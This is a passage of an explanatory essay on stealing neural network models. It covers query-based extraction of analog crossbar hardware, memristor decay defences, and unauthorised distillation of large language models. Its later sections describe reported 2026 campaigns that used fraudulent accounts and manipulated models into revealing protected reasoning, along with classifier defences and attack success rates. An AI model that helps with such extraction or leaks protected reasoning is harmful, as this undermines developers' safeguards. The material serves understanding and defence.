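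A copied model can be as accurate as the original without always giving the same answers. If each labels 90 of 100 images correctly but they make their mistakes on different images, they agree on only 80. A copy that always agreed with the original would repeat all ten of its mistakes. Repeating them helps an attacker find inputs that fool the original, but a thief who wants a working product is better off with a copy that doesn't make them.

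None of these goals requires the device's actual parameters. In many networks, each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the parameters that feed into such a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no set of queries can reveal which version the device holds. Recovering the exact function comes closest to requiring the parameters, because the known methods solve for them, though they can't determine this scaling or the order of the neurons. A thief who wants only agreement or accuracy can train a substitute on the victim's answers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a thief can build a copy that agrees with a classifier on a test set without recovering the classifier's parameters.

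A thief with suitable inputs may need few queries to match the accuracy of the victim model. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the thief the 50,000 images used to train the victim, but not their labels. The thief queried the victim for only 250 labels and trained a copy with MixMatch, a method that also learns from unlabelled images. The copy reached 88.0 percent accuracy, compared with 95.75 percent for the victim. With 4,000 labels, it reached 93.3 percent. On photographs of house numbers, a copy trained with 250 labels reached 95.8 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for the victim.

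Close agreement is harder to reach by training. In a test on clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues gave the thief the victim model's training images and training method, but the copies agreed with the victim on only about 93.4 percent of test images. Using the same random starting values and image order as well raised agreement to just 93.7 percent, because graphics processors add small variations. On random noise, agreement was about 60 percent. A copy made by training can therefore be as useful as the victim without computing the same function.

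### Recovering a single layer

The exact function is easiest to recover when the model is a single linear layer computed by one crossbar. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 parameters. If the thief sets the first input to 1 and the others to 0, the outputs are the 512 parameters attached to the first input. Repeating this for each input reveals the whole layer in 512 queries.

Other inputs work too, provided that none of the 512 is a weighted sum of the rest. If the columns of a matrix U hold the inputs and those of Y hold the outputs, the parameters W follow from

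$$Y = WU \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YU^{-1}$$

Merkel (2022) notes in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* that an attacker can solve for a crossbar in this way with at least as many independent queries as inputs. With fewer queries, some combinations of parameters remain unknown. Merkel found that also measuring the crossbar's power use can help an attacker train a better substitute.

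The values recovered by querying are portable because each query measures the cell and its converter together, which automatically corrects for the converter's error. In the two-by-two example, the converter on device A reads 10 percent high, and training has lowered the first conductance from 40 to 36.4 µS to compensate. If a user applies 0.10 volts to the first row alone, the column passes 3.64 µA and the converter reads 4.0. The user infers a conductance of 40 µS, which is the portable value. Someone who opened the chip and measured the cell directly would find 36.4 µS and would still need to correct for the converter.

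Merkel's calculation assumes noise-free measurements, but an analog device gives a slightly different output each time it receives the same query. The thief can average out this noise, as with power measurements. Repeating each of the 512 queries 100 times reduces the noise tenfold. At one microsecond per query, all 51,200 queries would take about 0.05 seconds. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated power measurements. Their attack failed less often on convolutional layers, where noise averaged out because the same multiplication is repeated many times, than on layers that perform it once.

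Better inputs reduce noise with far fewer queries. If two parameters are 3 and 1, the thief can measure their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, then calculate both parameters. Each result uses both readings, so its error is smaller by a factor of √2 than if the thief had measured each parameter once. With 512 inputs set to suitable patterns of +1 and −1, each result uses all 512 readings, and the noise falls by a factor of √512, or about 23. This reduces noise more than the 51,200 simpler queries do, as long as the noise doesn't grow with the inputs and the converter can handle the larger sums.

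### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging works only if the device stays the same during the measurements. A captor can finish 51,200 queries before the conductances drift noticeably, but a paying user limited to 1,000 a day would need 51 days. By then, the conductances may have drifted so much that the average doesn't describe the device on any single day. The user could repeat a few reference queries each day to correct for the average drift, but not for the drift of each cell. If the owner recalibrates the device often to keep it accurate for customers, it also becomes easier to copy.

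Without noise, averaging repeated queries can't recover the detail lost when a converter rounds the output. If the true output is 2.3 and the converter reports whole numbers, every reading is 2, and so is the average of 100 readings. A thief can get around this by varying another input whose effect on the output is known. If this adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 to the output, the converter reports 2 twice and 3 eight times, for an average of 2.8. Subtracting the average addition, 0.45, gives 2.35, which is much closer to the true value. Random noise about as large as the converter's step has a similar effect, so a noisy device can be easier to measure than a quiet one.

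Some errors depend on the input and recur whenever the thief repeats that input. These include the disturbances between rows and the voltage drops that Filippeschi and colleagues observed, which keep a crossbar from being perfectly linear. A thief who wants to copy the exact function has to include these errors in a model of the circuit, but this may not be necessary to match the original's accuracy, because many networks tolerate errors of a few percent.

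### Exact extraction of deep networks

In a deep network, the thief can't directly choose the inputs of the later layers or see the outputs of the earlier ones. The main methods of exact extraction get around this by looking for the points where a ReLU neuron switches on. Take a network with one hidden neuron, whose output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 1)$$

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, the neuron is about to switch on. A slight increase in x₁ makes the output rise with a slope of 6, and a slight increase in x₂ makes it rise with a slope of 12, so the thief learns that the neuron's second parameter is twice its first. In a larger network, the thief searches along random lines for bends in the output and measures how the slope changes at each one. Once the thief knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

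In 1994, Fefferman proved that the outputs of one type of network determine its parameters, up to trivial changes. Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack that used only inputs and outputs. It worked on networks with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters. The average error in the first layer's parameters was about 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 in an earlier attack that measured electromagnetic emissions from a processor.

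Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then extended the method to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their main difficulty was that a bend shows where a neuron switches but not on which side it is active, which is known as its sign. They tried the possible combinations of signs, whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and got no further than three hidden layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to recover the signs in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They used it on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but assumed that the attacker had already recovered everything else. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues tested the whole process in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) and found that recovering everything except the signs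 was the bottleneck. After more than 36 hours, they had not recovered the fourth layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer.

More recent attacks work on deeper networks, but these are still tiny. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues used raw outputs to extract networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo needed only the label that the network output for each input. The networks they attacked had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on images of digits or clothing.

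| Study | What the thief sees | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw outputs | 1 | 1.2 million | Agreement on 99.98% of test images |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | 8 | – | Error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100.0% agreement on random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement on random inputs |

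The number of queries is large because most labels give the thief little information. Biswas and colleagues note that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. The smaller network that Ito and colleagues attacked has about 13,500 parameters, or 108,000 bits at 8 bits each. In principle, 33,000 well-chosen labels could carry that much information. The attack used over 5 billion queries, mostly to find the points where a neuron switches on or off and bends the boundary between two labels.

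Current methods are still far from extracting exact copies of the networks people use in practice. Biswas and colleagues attacked two networks trained on small colour photographs and gave their method more access than a real thief would have, including to the networks' internal signals. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of images.

### The precision these attacks need

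All of these methods depend on very precise outputs, because the thief has to measure slopes over very short distances to avoid switching other neurons by accident. Liu and colleagues assume that the victim computes in 64-bit arithmetic, and Ito and colleagues also assume high precision. In the example above, increasing x₁ by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0006. This change is easy to detect in 64-bit arithmetic, but an 8-bit converter that covers the range from 0 to 1 has steps of about 0.004, so its reading would probably not change.

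If the output also had random noise of about 0.004, the thief could average it out over repeated readings. Measuring a change of 0.0006 to within 1 percent would take about 900,000 readings at each of two points. Measuring it to within one part in a million would take 100 million times as many. Ito and colleagues needed roughly that precision, since the directions they recovered for each hidden neuron were accurate to about 0.00001. A thief could take larger steps where few neurons switch, but those places are harder to find in large networks.

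Small errors in the recovered parameters also accumulate from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues found that these errors block the extraction of deeper layers, even with 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues had a way to double the number of correct bits in the layers recovered so far, but only up to the precision of the victim's own arithmetic. On an analog device, noise and the converters would set this limit much lower.

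The cells may not survive the attack either. In the idealised memristor model of Yang and colleagues, a cell would reach the end of its range after about 4 million one-microsecond reads at 0.5 volts. Real cells can last much longer. The two-state cells in RePACK's key circuit showed no errors after 100 million reads, but that is still far fewer than the attack's 5 billion.

An analog device that reveals only its final outputs therefore seems fairly safe from exact extraction by known methods. This protection comes from the device's imprecision, not from the model being bound to it, so a digital model could have it too. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes small additional networks that pass on a digital model's signals with slight noise. On handwritten digits, they lowered accuracy only from 99.11 percent to about 99 percent.

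Imprecision is a weaker obstacle to a thief who trains a substitute, because the training data can include the device's errors. Research on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail, offers a parallel. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that crossbar errors made such inputs less effective, raising accuracy by up to 35 percentage points. This protection worked against attackers who didn't know about the analog hardware, but attackers who included a model of the hardware in their calculations got around it.

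### Unclonable devices, learnable functions

The success of substitutes indicates that even perfectly unclonable hardware does not protect a function that a user can learn from its outputs, because the user can run the learned function on another device.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an extreme case of this limit in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009). Quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state, so Aaronson asked whether such a state could serve as a program that customers can run but not duplicate. This is impossible for any function that customers can efficiently learn from inputs and outputs. They can run the program on enough inputs to work out the function, then write an ordinary program that computes it without the quantum state.

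"Efficiently" means that the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. Aaronson proved that functions that are not learnable in this sense can be copy-protected in an idealised setting where everyone can consult a certain hypothetical quantum device. In that setting, learnability determines whether a function can be protected. The proof doesn't show that real hardware could provide this protection, and ordinary analog chips lack the quantum guarantee against copying.

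The physical unclonable functions (PUFs) of the previous section demonstrated the same limit in practice. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair and colleagues showed that software could predict the responses of several designs. One target was the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a chain of, say, 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths, and the response indicates which signal arrives first. There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, so nobody could record all the responses.

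But the delays in the stages simply add up. The response is therefore

$$r = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{65} w_i\,\phi_i\right)$$

where each φ_i is +1 or −1 and follows from the challenge by a known rule, and the 65 numbers w_i depend on the delays. This is the same calculation as in a crossbar column that adds up its products and outputs only the sign. Rührmair and colleagues trained a simple model on about 2,500 challenges and responses from a simulated PUF of this type, and it predicted 99 percent of the other responses. Designs that combined several such circuits were much harder to predict. Making a second chip with exactly the same delays would still have been practically impossible, but an impostor who could predict the responses didn't need one.

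A trained neural network is in some ways easier to copy than a PUF. A PUF is designed to give responses that look random, whereas a network that recognises objects or translates text computes a regular function, which its developer found by training on examples. A thief who trains another network on similar examples, labelled by querying the original, should therefore reach similar accuracy. But this may cost about as much as the original training, especially if the thief also has to collect the inputs. In that case the thief gains little, even though the function is learnable in Aaronson's sense.

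### When the outputs reveal too little

Some functions cannot be learned efficiently from queries, and an unclonable device can protect these. The simplest case is a device that answers yes to one secret password and no to everything else. Someone who tries random passwords will almost always get no, and would need about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average to find a 128-bit password.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for any whole number k, some neural networks of width 3k take about p^k queries to extract exactly, where p is the number of values each input can have. A pixel commonly has 256 values, so a network of width 30 could require 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, queries. These networks output zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which a thief has to find.

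However, a copy that always outputs zero would agree with such a network on almost every input, so only the rare behaviour is hard to learn. Binding could protect most of a device's value if that value lies in recognising one secret signal. But a thief who wants a device for classifying ordinary photographs can learn that ability from ordinary photographs, without learning the rare behaviour.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that, for most common training methods, the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random parameters grows exponentially with its depth. Trained networks do not have random parameters, and the experiments above show that copies can match them closely on ordinary images. The proof may still help explain why copies agree much less with the original networks on unusual inputs.

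An owner can also make a learnable function hard to learn by limiting the number of answers. The sealed instrument in the first section gives one yes-or-no signal a day, or at most about 3,650 bits in ten years, which is less than the information in 500 8-bit parameters. A thief who can't learn enough from the outputs has to obtain the parameters or the device, and binding then makes a real difference. But someone who captures an ordinary analog chip can run it as often as they like, unless the hardware limits its use.

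### The captured drone

Yang, Liu and colleagues proposed such a limit for memristor chips in *Security of neuromorphic computing* (2016) and developed it further in the later paper that dismissed direct probing as impossible. Their example is a drone that carries an image-processing network on a memristor chip. An enemy captures the drone, feeds images to the chip, records its outputs and uses them to train a copy. Such a capture is plausible, since *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) mentions reports that Iran captured a US drone by jamming its sensors and sending it false GPS coordinates.

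Yang and colleagues first attacked a support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network) that recognised handwritten digits. After 900 queries, the copies labelled about 90 percent of digits correctly. Copies of other model types did about as well as copies that were also support vector machines, so the thief didn't need to know what kind of model was on the device.

A model trained on the correct labels reached about the same accuracy as the copy with the same number of images, so the device served only as a source of labels. Anyone can label handwritten digits, so a thief could have trained a similar model without the drone. Querying the device is more useful to a thief when labels are expensive, for example when only a few specialists can interpret the images.

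### Memristors that wear out with use

Yang and colleagues propose a defence based on the fact that reading a memristor slightly changes its conductance. Designers normally try to minimise this effect, but the defence strengthens it, for example by raising the read voltage, so that each query shifts the network's parameters a little. The owner's base station periodically recalibrates the drone. A captured drone is no longer recalibrated, so its answers get worse as the captor uses it, and a copy trained on those answers learns the errors.

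In the simplest design, accuracy falls steadily from the start. Yang and colleagues preferred a revised design in which accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly, so that honest users notice little before the next calibration. They simulated both designs on Digit, a set of handwritten digits with 500 training images. The revised design's error rate stayed below 20 percent for the first 100 queries and rose to over 70 percent by the 200th. The simplest design's error rate climbed gradually to about 60 percent over 500 queries.

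Yang and colleagues then tested how good a copy could get under assumptions that favoured the thief. The thief had the original training images and used the type of model that copied best. Copies improved at first, but got worse once the harm from bad answers outweighed the benefit of more data. The best copy of the revised device reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 85.4 percent for the simpler design. Yang and colleagues add that real thieves would probably do worse because they wouldn't know when to stop.

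But a thief could detect the decay by repeating some of the early queries, and discard the recent data if the answers have changed. The thief could also test the device on a few images whose correct labels they already know. These checks could bring a copy close to the 78.5 percent, but not past it.

Yang and colleagues also considered a thief who knows about the defence and orders the inputs to slow the decay. Sending all the images of one digit before moving on to the next wears out the device fastest, because similar images use the same cells. The thief could also choose each image to be as different as possible from the last, or choose it based on the device's previous answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the defence still works, and argue that the thief can't repair the data by guessing which labels are wrong. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the thief changes 10 at random, the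 chance of picking five of the wrong ones is about 0.06 percent.

The defence limits the number of good answers, so a thief who needs fewer of them can still succeed. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch to train copies that reached 88 percent accuracy on a harder task from 250 answers, although the training also used 50,000 unlabelled images. Someone who captured several drones with the same training could combine the early answers from each. Ten drones that each give 100 good answers would give 1,000, more than the 900 in the undefended example.

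The evidence for the defence is also limited to simulations of very small networks, and nobody appears to have built a chip that uses it. The simulated chip had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and its cells followed the idealised memristor model. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell more abruptly in networks with more layers, as they wanted, but they tested no more than three hidden layers.

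The main drawback of the decay is that honest users' queries wear out the device too. In the Digit simulation, the average error rate rose by less than 5 percentage points over the first 50 queries, but a drone that classified ten images a second would make 50 queries in five seconds. Calibration is also laborious in the proposed scheme, because the drone has to contact the base station, receive the encrypted training data and train its chip again. The owner could slow the decay, but a captor would then get more good answers as well. If a mission requires 10,000 reliable answers without contact with the base station, someone who captures the drone just after calibration can get nearly all of them.

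The scheme also fails if the thief can recalibrate the device. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky (2022), in *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems*, point out that Yang and colleagues assume unauthorised users can't do this. The review describes a similar defence that relies on the same assumption. It stores the most important parameters in unstable magnetic cells, which lose their values unless the device refreshes them regularly. In both cases, the model's safety depends on the authentication that controls calibration or refreshing, and a digital device could use authentication to refuse unauthorised queries. Decay adds a limit that a thief can't remove just by bypassing a query counter, but only while the thief can't recalibrate the device.

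## Distillation through stolen or disguised access

Exact extraction still works only on tiny networks, but companies already build large language models using distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model.

### How text carries capability

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to y_n. The thief then trains the student to minimise

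$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. Over millions of answers, the cheapest way for the student to predict the teacher's text is to adopt the patterns behind it, such as how to break a programming task into steps, and these also help with tasks the teacher never answered.

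The formula contains only text and the student's own probabilities, so the thief doesn't need the teacher's parameters. The student can be larger or smaller than the teacher, have a different architecture, and run on ordinary graphics processors even if the teacher runs on crossbars. Analog noise makes little difference, because if it causes the teacher to word the same answer in two ways, the thief can use both as training examples.

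The thief also controls the prompts, and the think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to use and how many. The thief can also have the student write several answers to a problem, have the teacher score them, and train the student to make the better answers more likely. Even a score from 1 to 10 contains some information about the student's mistakes, so an owner could not entirely prevent this by allowing only very short outputs.

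The most useful text for training a student model is often the reasoning, or chain of thought, that the original model writes before its answer. With a mathematics problem, for example, the student can learn from the steps as well as the answer. Several developers therefore hide the full reasoning and show users only a summary.

Distillation requires a student model that can already read, write and program fairly well, and enough hardware to train it further. If 16 million exchanges contain 1,000 tokens each, they amount to 16 billion tokens, far too few to train a large language model from scratch. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's point that large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power.

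### The campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell distillation as a service. The disputes of 2026 concern distillation without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

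That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have achieved little. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

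MiniMax concentrated on Claude's programming and use of software tools, and Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

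In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how the companies develop AI. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

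At the end of that month, OpenAI described a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and the number of such users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI states that the operators manipulated the model into repeating protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected.

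### What remains allegation

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic named had replied when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the February accusations. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

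Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation itself legitimate. They object to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of the developers' terms, though Fortune (2026) noted in February that the line between such conduct and standard industry practice is blurred.

The evidence is strongest for the number of requests, which a developer can count on its own servers, and weaker for who sent them. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and names the kinds of evidence it used, such as network addresses and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

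The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind. For Moonshot, they list GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need to disguise its use of the model.

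How much capability the companies gained is the least certain part. The agencies say distillation shortened development considerably and made it cheaper. This is plausible, since a company would hardly pay for millions of exchanges and keep replacing banned accounts if it gained nothing. But measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the harvested data, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than 1 percent of the total, but a few thousand well-chosen problems with full reasoning could improve a model more than millions of routine answers.

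### Hiding the reasoning

Controlled experiments by the American developers give some idea of how much different kinds of output help a student model. In an Anthropic test that 许 describes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, but the student trained on summaries still scored almost nine-tenths as high.

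OpenAI ran a similar comparison for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published in November 2026. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model, but one learned from the teacher's full reasoning and the other from the summaries that users can see. Both then received a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct solutions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the scores in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

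| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning allowed in the test | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 1.5 | 13.3 |
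| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the maximum allowance of about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on full reasoning did better on both tests. With only about 16,000 tokens, the other student did better on ExploitBench, possibly because the first had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI concludes that a thief can transfer less capability when the reasoning is protected, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

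The table also shows how a thief might use reinforcement learning to make up for missing reasoning. After this training, the student that had seen only summaries scored 30.6 percent on SEC-bench Pro, more than twice the other student's score before reinforcement learning. A company with enough computing power could recover much of what the summaries leave out this way, though a rival with the full reasoning could use the same training and stay ahead.

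Both experiments compare one distilled student with another, so they measure what full reasoning adds to summaries, not how much either student gained from the teacher. They also provide no direct evidence about the Chinese models.

### Blocking the harvest

Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that the number of extracted reasoning tokens fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure therefore covers only hidden reasoning, and a distiller can still collect ordinary answers. It also excludes any extraction that Anthropic doesn't notice.

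Anthropic uses three kinds of defence, according to 许. It restricts who can reuse a model's hidden reasoning and prevents newer customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation. A pair of classifiers (programs that sort requests into suspicious and harmless ones) screens for attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay even for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

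OpenAI tested its defences with six attacking models that adapted their approach and had only the information an outside user would have. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

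If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, a thief who wanted 10,000 pieces of earlier reasoning would have needed about 18,500 attempts before and would need 5 million now. That is still smaller than MiniMax's alleged campaign. But 5 million similar, suspicious attempts are much easier to spot than 5 million ordinary questions, and OpenAI says it already shuts down thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The weakness in this reasoning is the assumption of independence, because a thief who found one working method could repeat it until OpenAI noticed, as the operators did in July.

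Another approach is to let the thief have the reasoning but make it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its next token so that, among tokens that fit the text, it favours those that would most harm a model trained on them. On mathematics problems, students learned much less from this text than from ordinary text, even when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. In one example from a talk about the work, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, the teacher solved about 80 percent of the problems and the students' accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 percent.

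The altered text looked mostly reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money. The speaker acknowledged that a thief could probably filter such things out. The NSA, CISA and FBI still recommend subtly changing the answers given to companies suspected of distillation. They warn, however, that these companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

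All these defences face the same difficulty, which is that the outputs that make a model useful to customers can also make it easier to imitate. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a contest between a teacher that has to stay useful and a student that adapts. An owner can withhold the model's reasoning, but a student can still learn from the answers that customers pay for.

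### How much one device could give away

Distillation can still work in principle when the teacher model runs on a one-of-a-kind analog device, because unclonable hardware doesn't stop a student model from learning the teacher's function from its outputs. However, a thief may be able to collect fewer outputs, since a developer can run a digital model on thousands of processors at once but has only one copy of a device-bound model.

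If a thief wants N exchanges, each takes t seconds and the owner's hardware can handle S of them at a time, collecting them takes

$$T = \frac{N\,t}{S}$$

Sixteen million exchanges of ten seconds each would take about five years in a single stream, or about 18 days in 100 parallel streams.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Time in one stream | Time in 100 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 17 days | 4 hours |
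| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 1.1 years | 4 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 4.1 years | 15 days |
| All three | 16 million | 5.1 years | 18.5 days |

These times assume that the thief has sole use of the device. A thief who hid among honest customers and used a tenth of its capacity would need 50 years for the 16 million exchanges, and the model would be worthless by then. Even the five years needed with sole use is a long time in this business, given that MiniMax switched to a newer teacher within a day.

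A smaller campaign would still be feasible. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take less than six months at a tenth of the device's capacity. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted at the height of the July campaign would take less than two days at full capacity. A single device therefore protects a broad range of abilities better than it protects one narrow skill, which a thief might learn from a modest number of good examples.

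The calculation also depends on the device's speed, which is one of the attractions of analog hardware. A device that finished each exchange in a tenth of a second would produce as much as 100 slower streams, and the five years would shrink to 18 days again. The same would happen if the owner built 100 devices. If each had learned separately, they would be 100 somewhat different teachers, but a thief could combine their answers in one training set.

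### Scarcity without analog hardware

Fewer outputs are also easier to monitor. A device that handles one exchange at a time, at ten seconds each, produces 8,640 exchanges a day. If skimming each one takes a minute, 18 people working eight-hour shifts could skim them all. With so little output to sell, the owner would probably have few customers and could check who they were, which is hard for a company with thousands of new accounts a day.

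But the protection in both cases comes from scarce access. The owner of a digital model could impose the same limit by running a single copy and selling 8,640 exchanges a day to the same few customers, or could keep the model for internal use. Developers mostly choose not to, because they sell access. Anthropic says that turning away distillers, who pay for their traffic, has already cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. The owner of a device-bound model would have to give up much more, since honest customers would have to wait in the same queue.

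The one real difference is that an attacker who controls the servers, or an owner who needs money, can raise a digital limit in minutes by changing a setting, while nobody can turn one analog device into 100 that way. The physical limit is therefore more credible, for example to a government that wants assurance about how widely a dangerous model is available. However, its strength depends on how hard it is to make a second device with the same abilities, and the earlier evidence on transfer between chips suggests that this may often be only moderately hard.

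### Stored conversations

A rate limit slows down someone who queries the device, but not an insider who copies the answers it has already given to other people. If the device runs without interruption for five years and the owner keeps every conversation, the archive will contain about 16 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each and four bytes per token, that is 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. At 100 megabytes per second, an insider could copy it in about 11 minutes and would then have as much data as five years of continuous querying would produce.

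Limits on data leaving a building protect this archive less than they protect the parameters of a large digital model. At the earlier example's rate of 10 gigabytes a day, the whole archive would be out in less than a week. Compression would shorten this further because text compresses well.

As training data, the archive is limited to what customers happened to ask, so the thief can't target a particular skill as a distiller can. Many of the questions will also be repetitive or trivial. But if the owner stores the model's full hidden reasoning for its own research, the archive may include it, and could then be more useful than anything a paying user could collect.

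An owner can reduce the risk by deleting conversations quickly, encrypting them under keys that few employees can use, and not storing the reasoning. This conflicts with monitoring, because a distillation campaign can often be detected only by comparing thousands of requests over weeks. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the prompts and account details but delete the answers, though the owner would then have more trouble telling what a distiller had taken.

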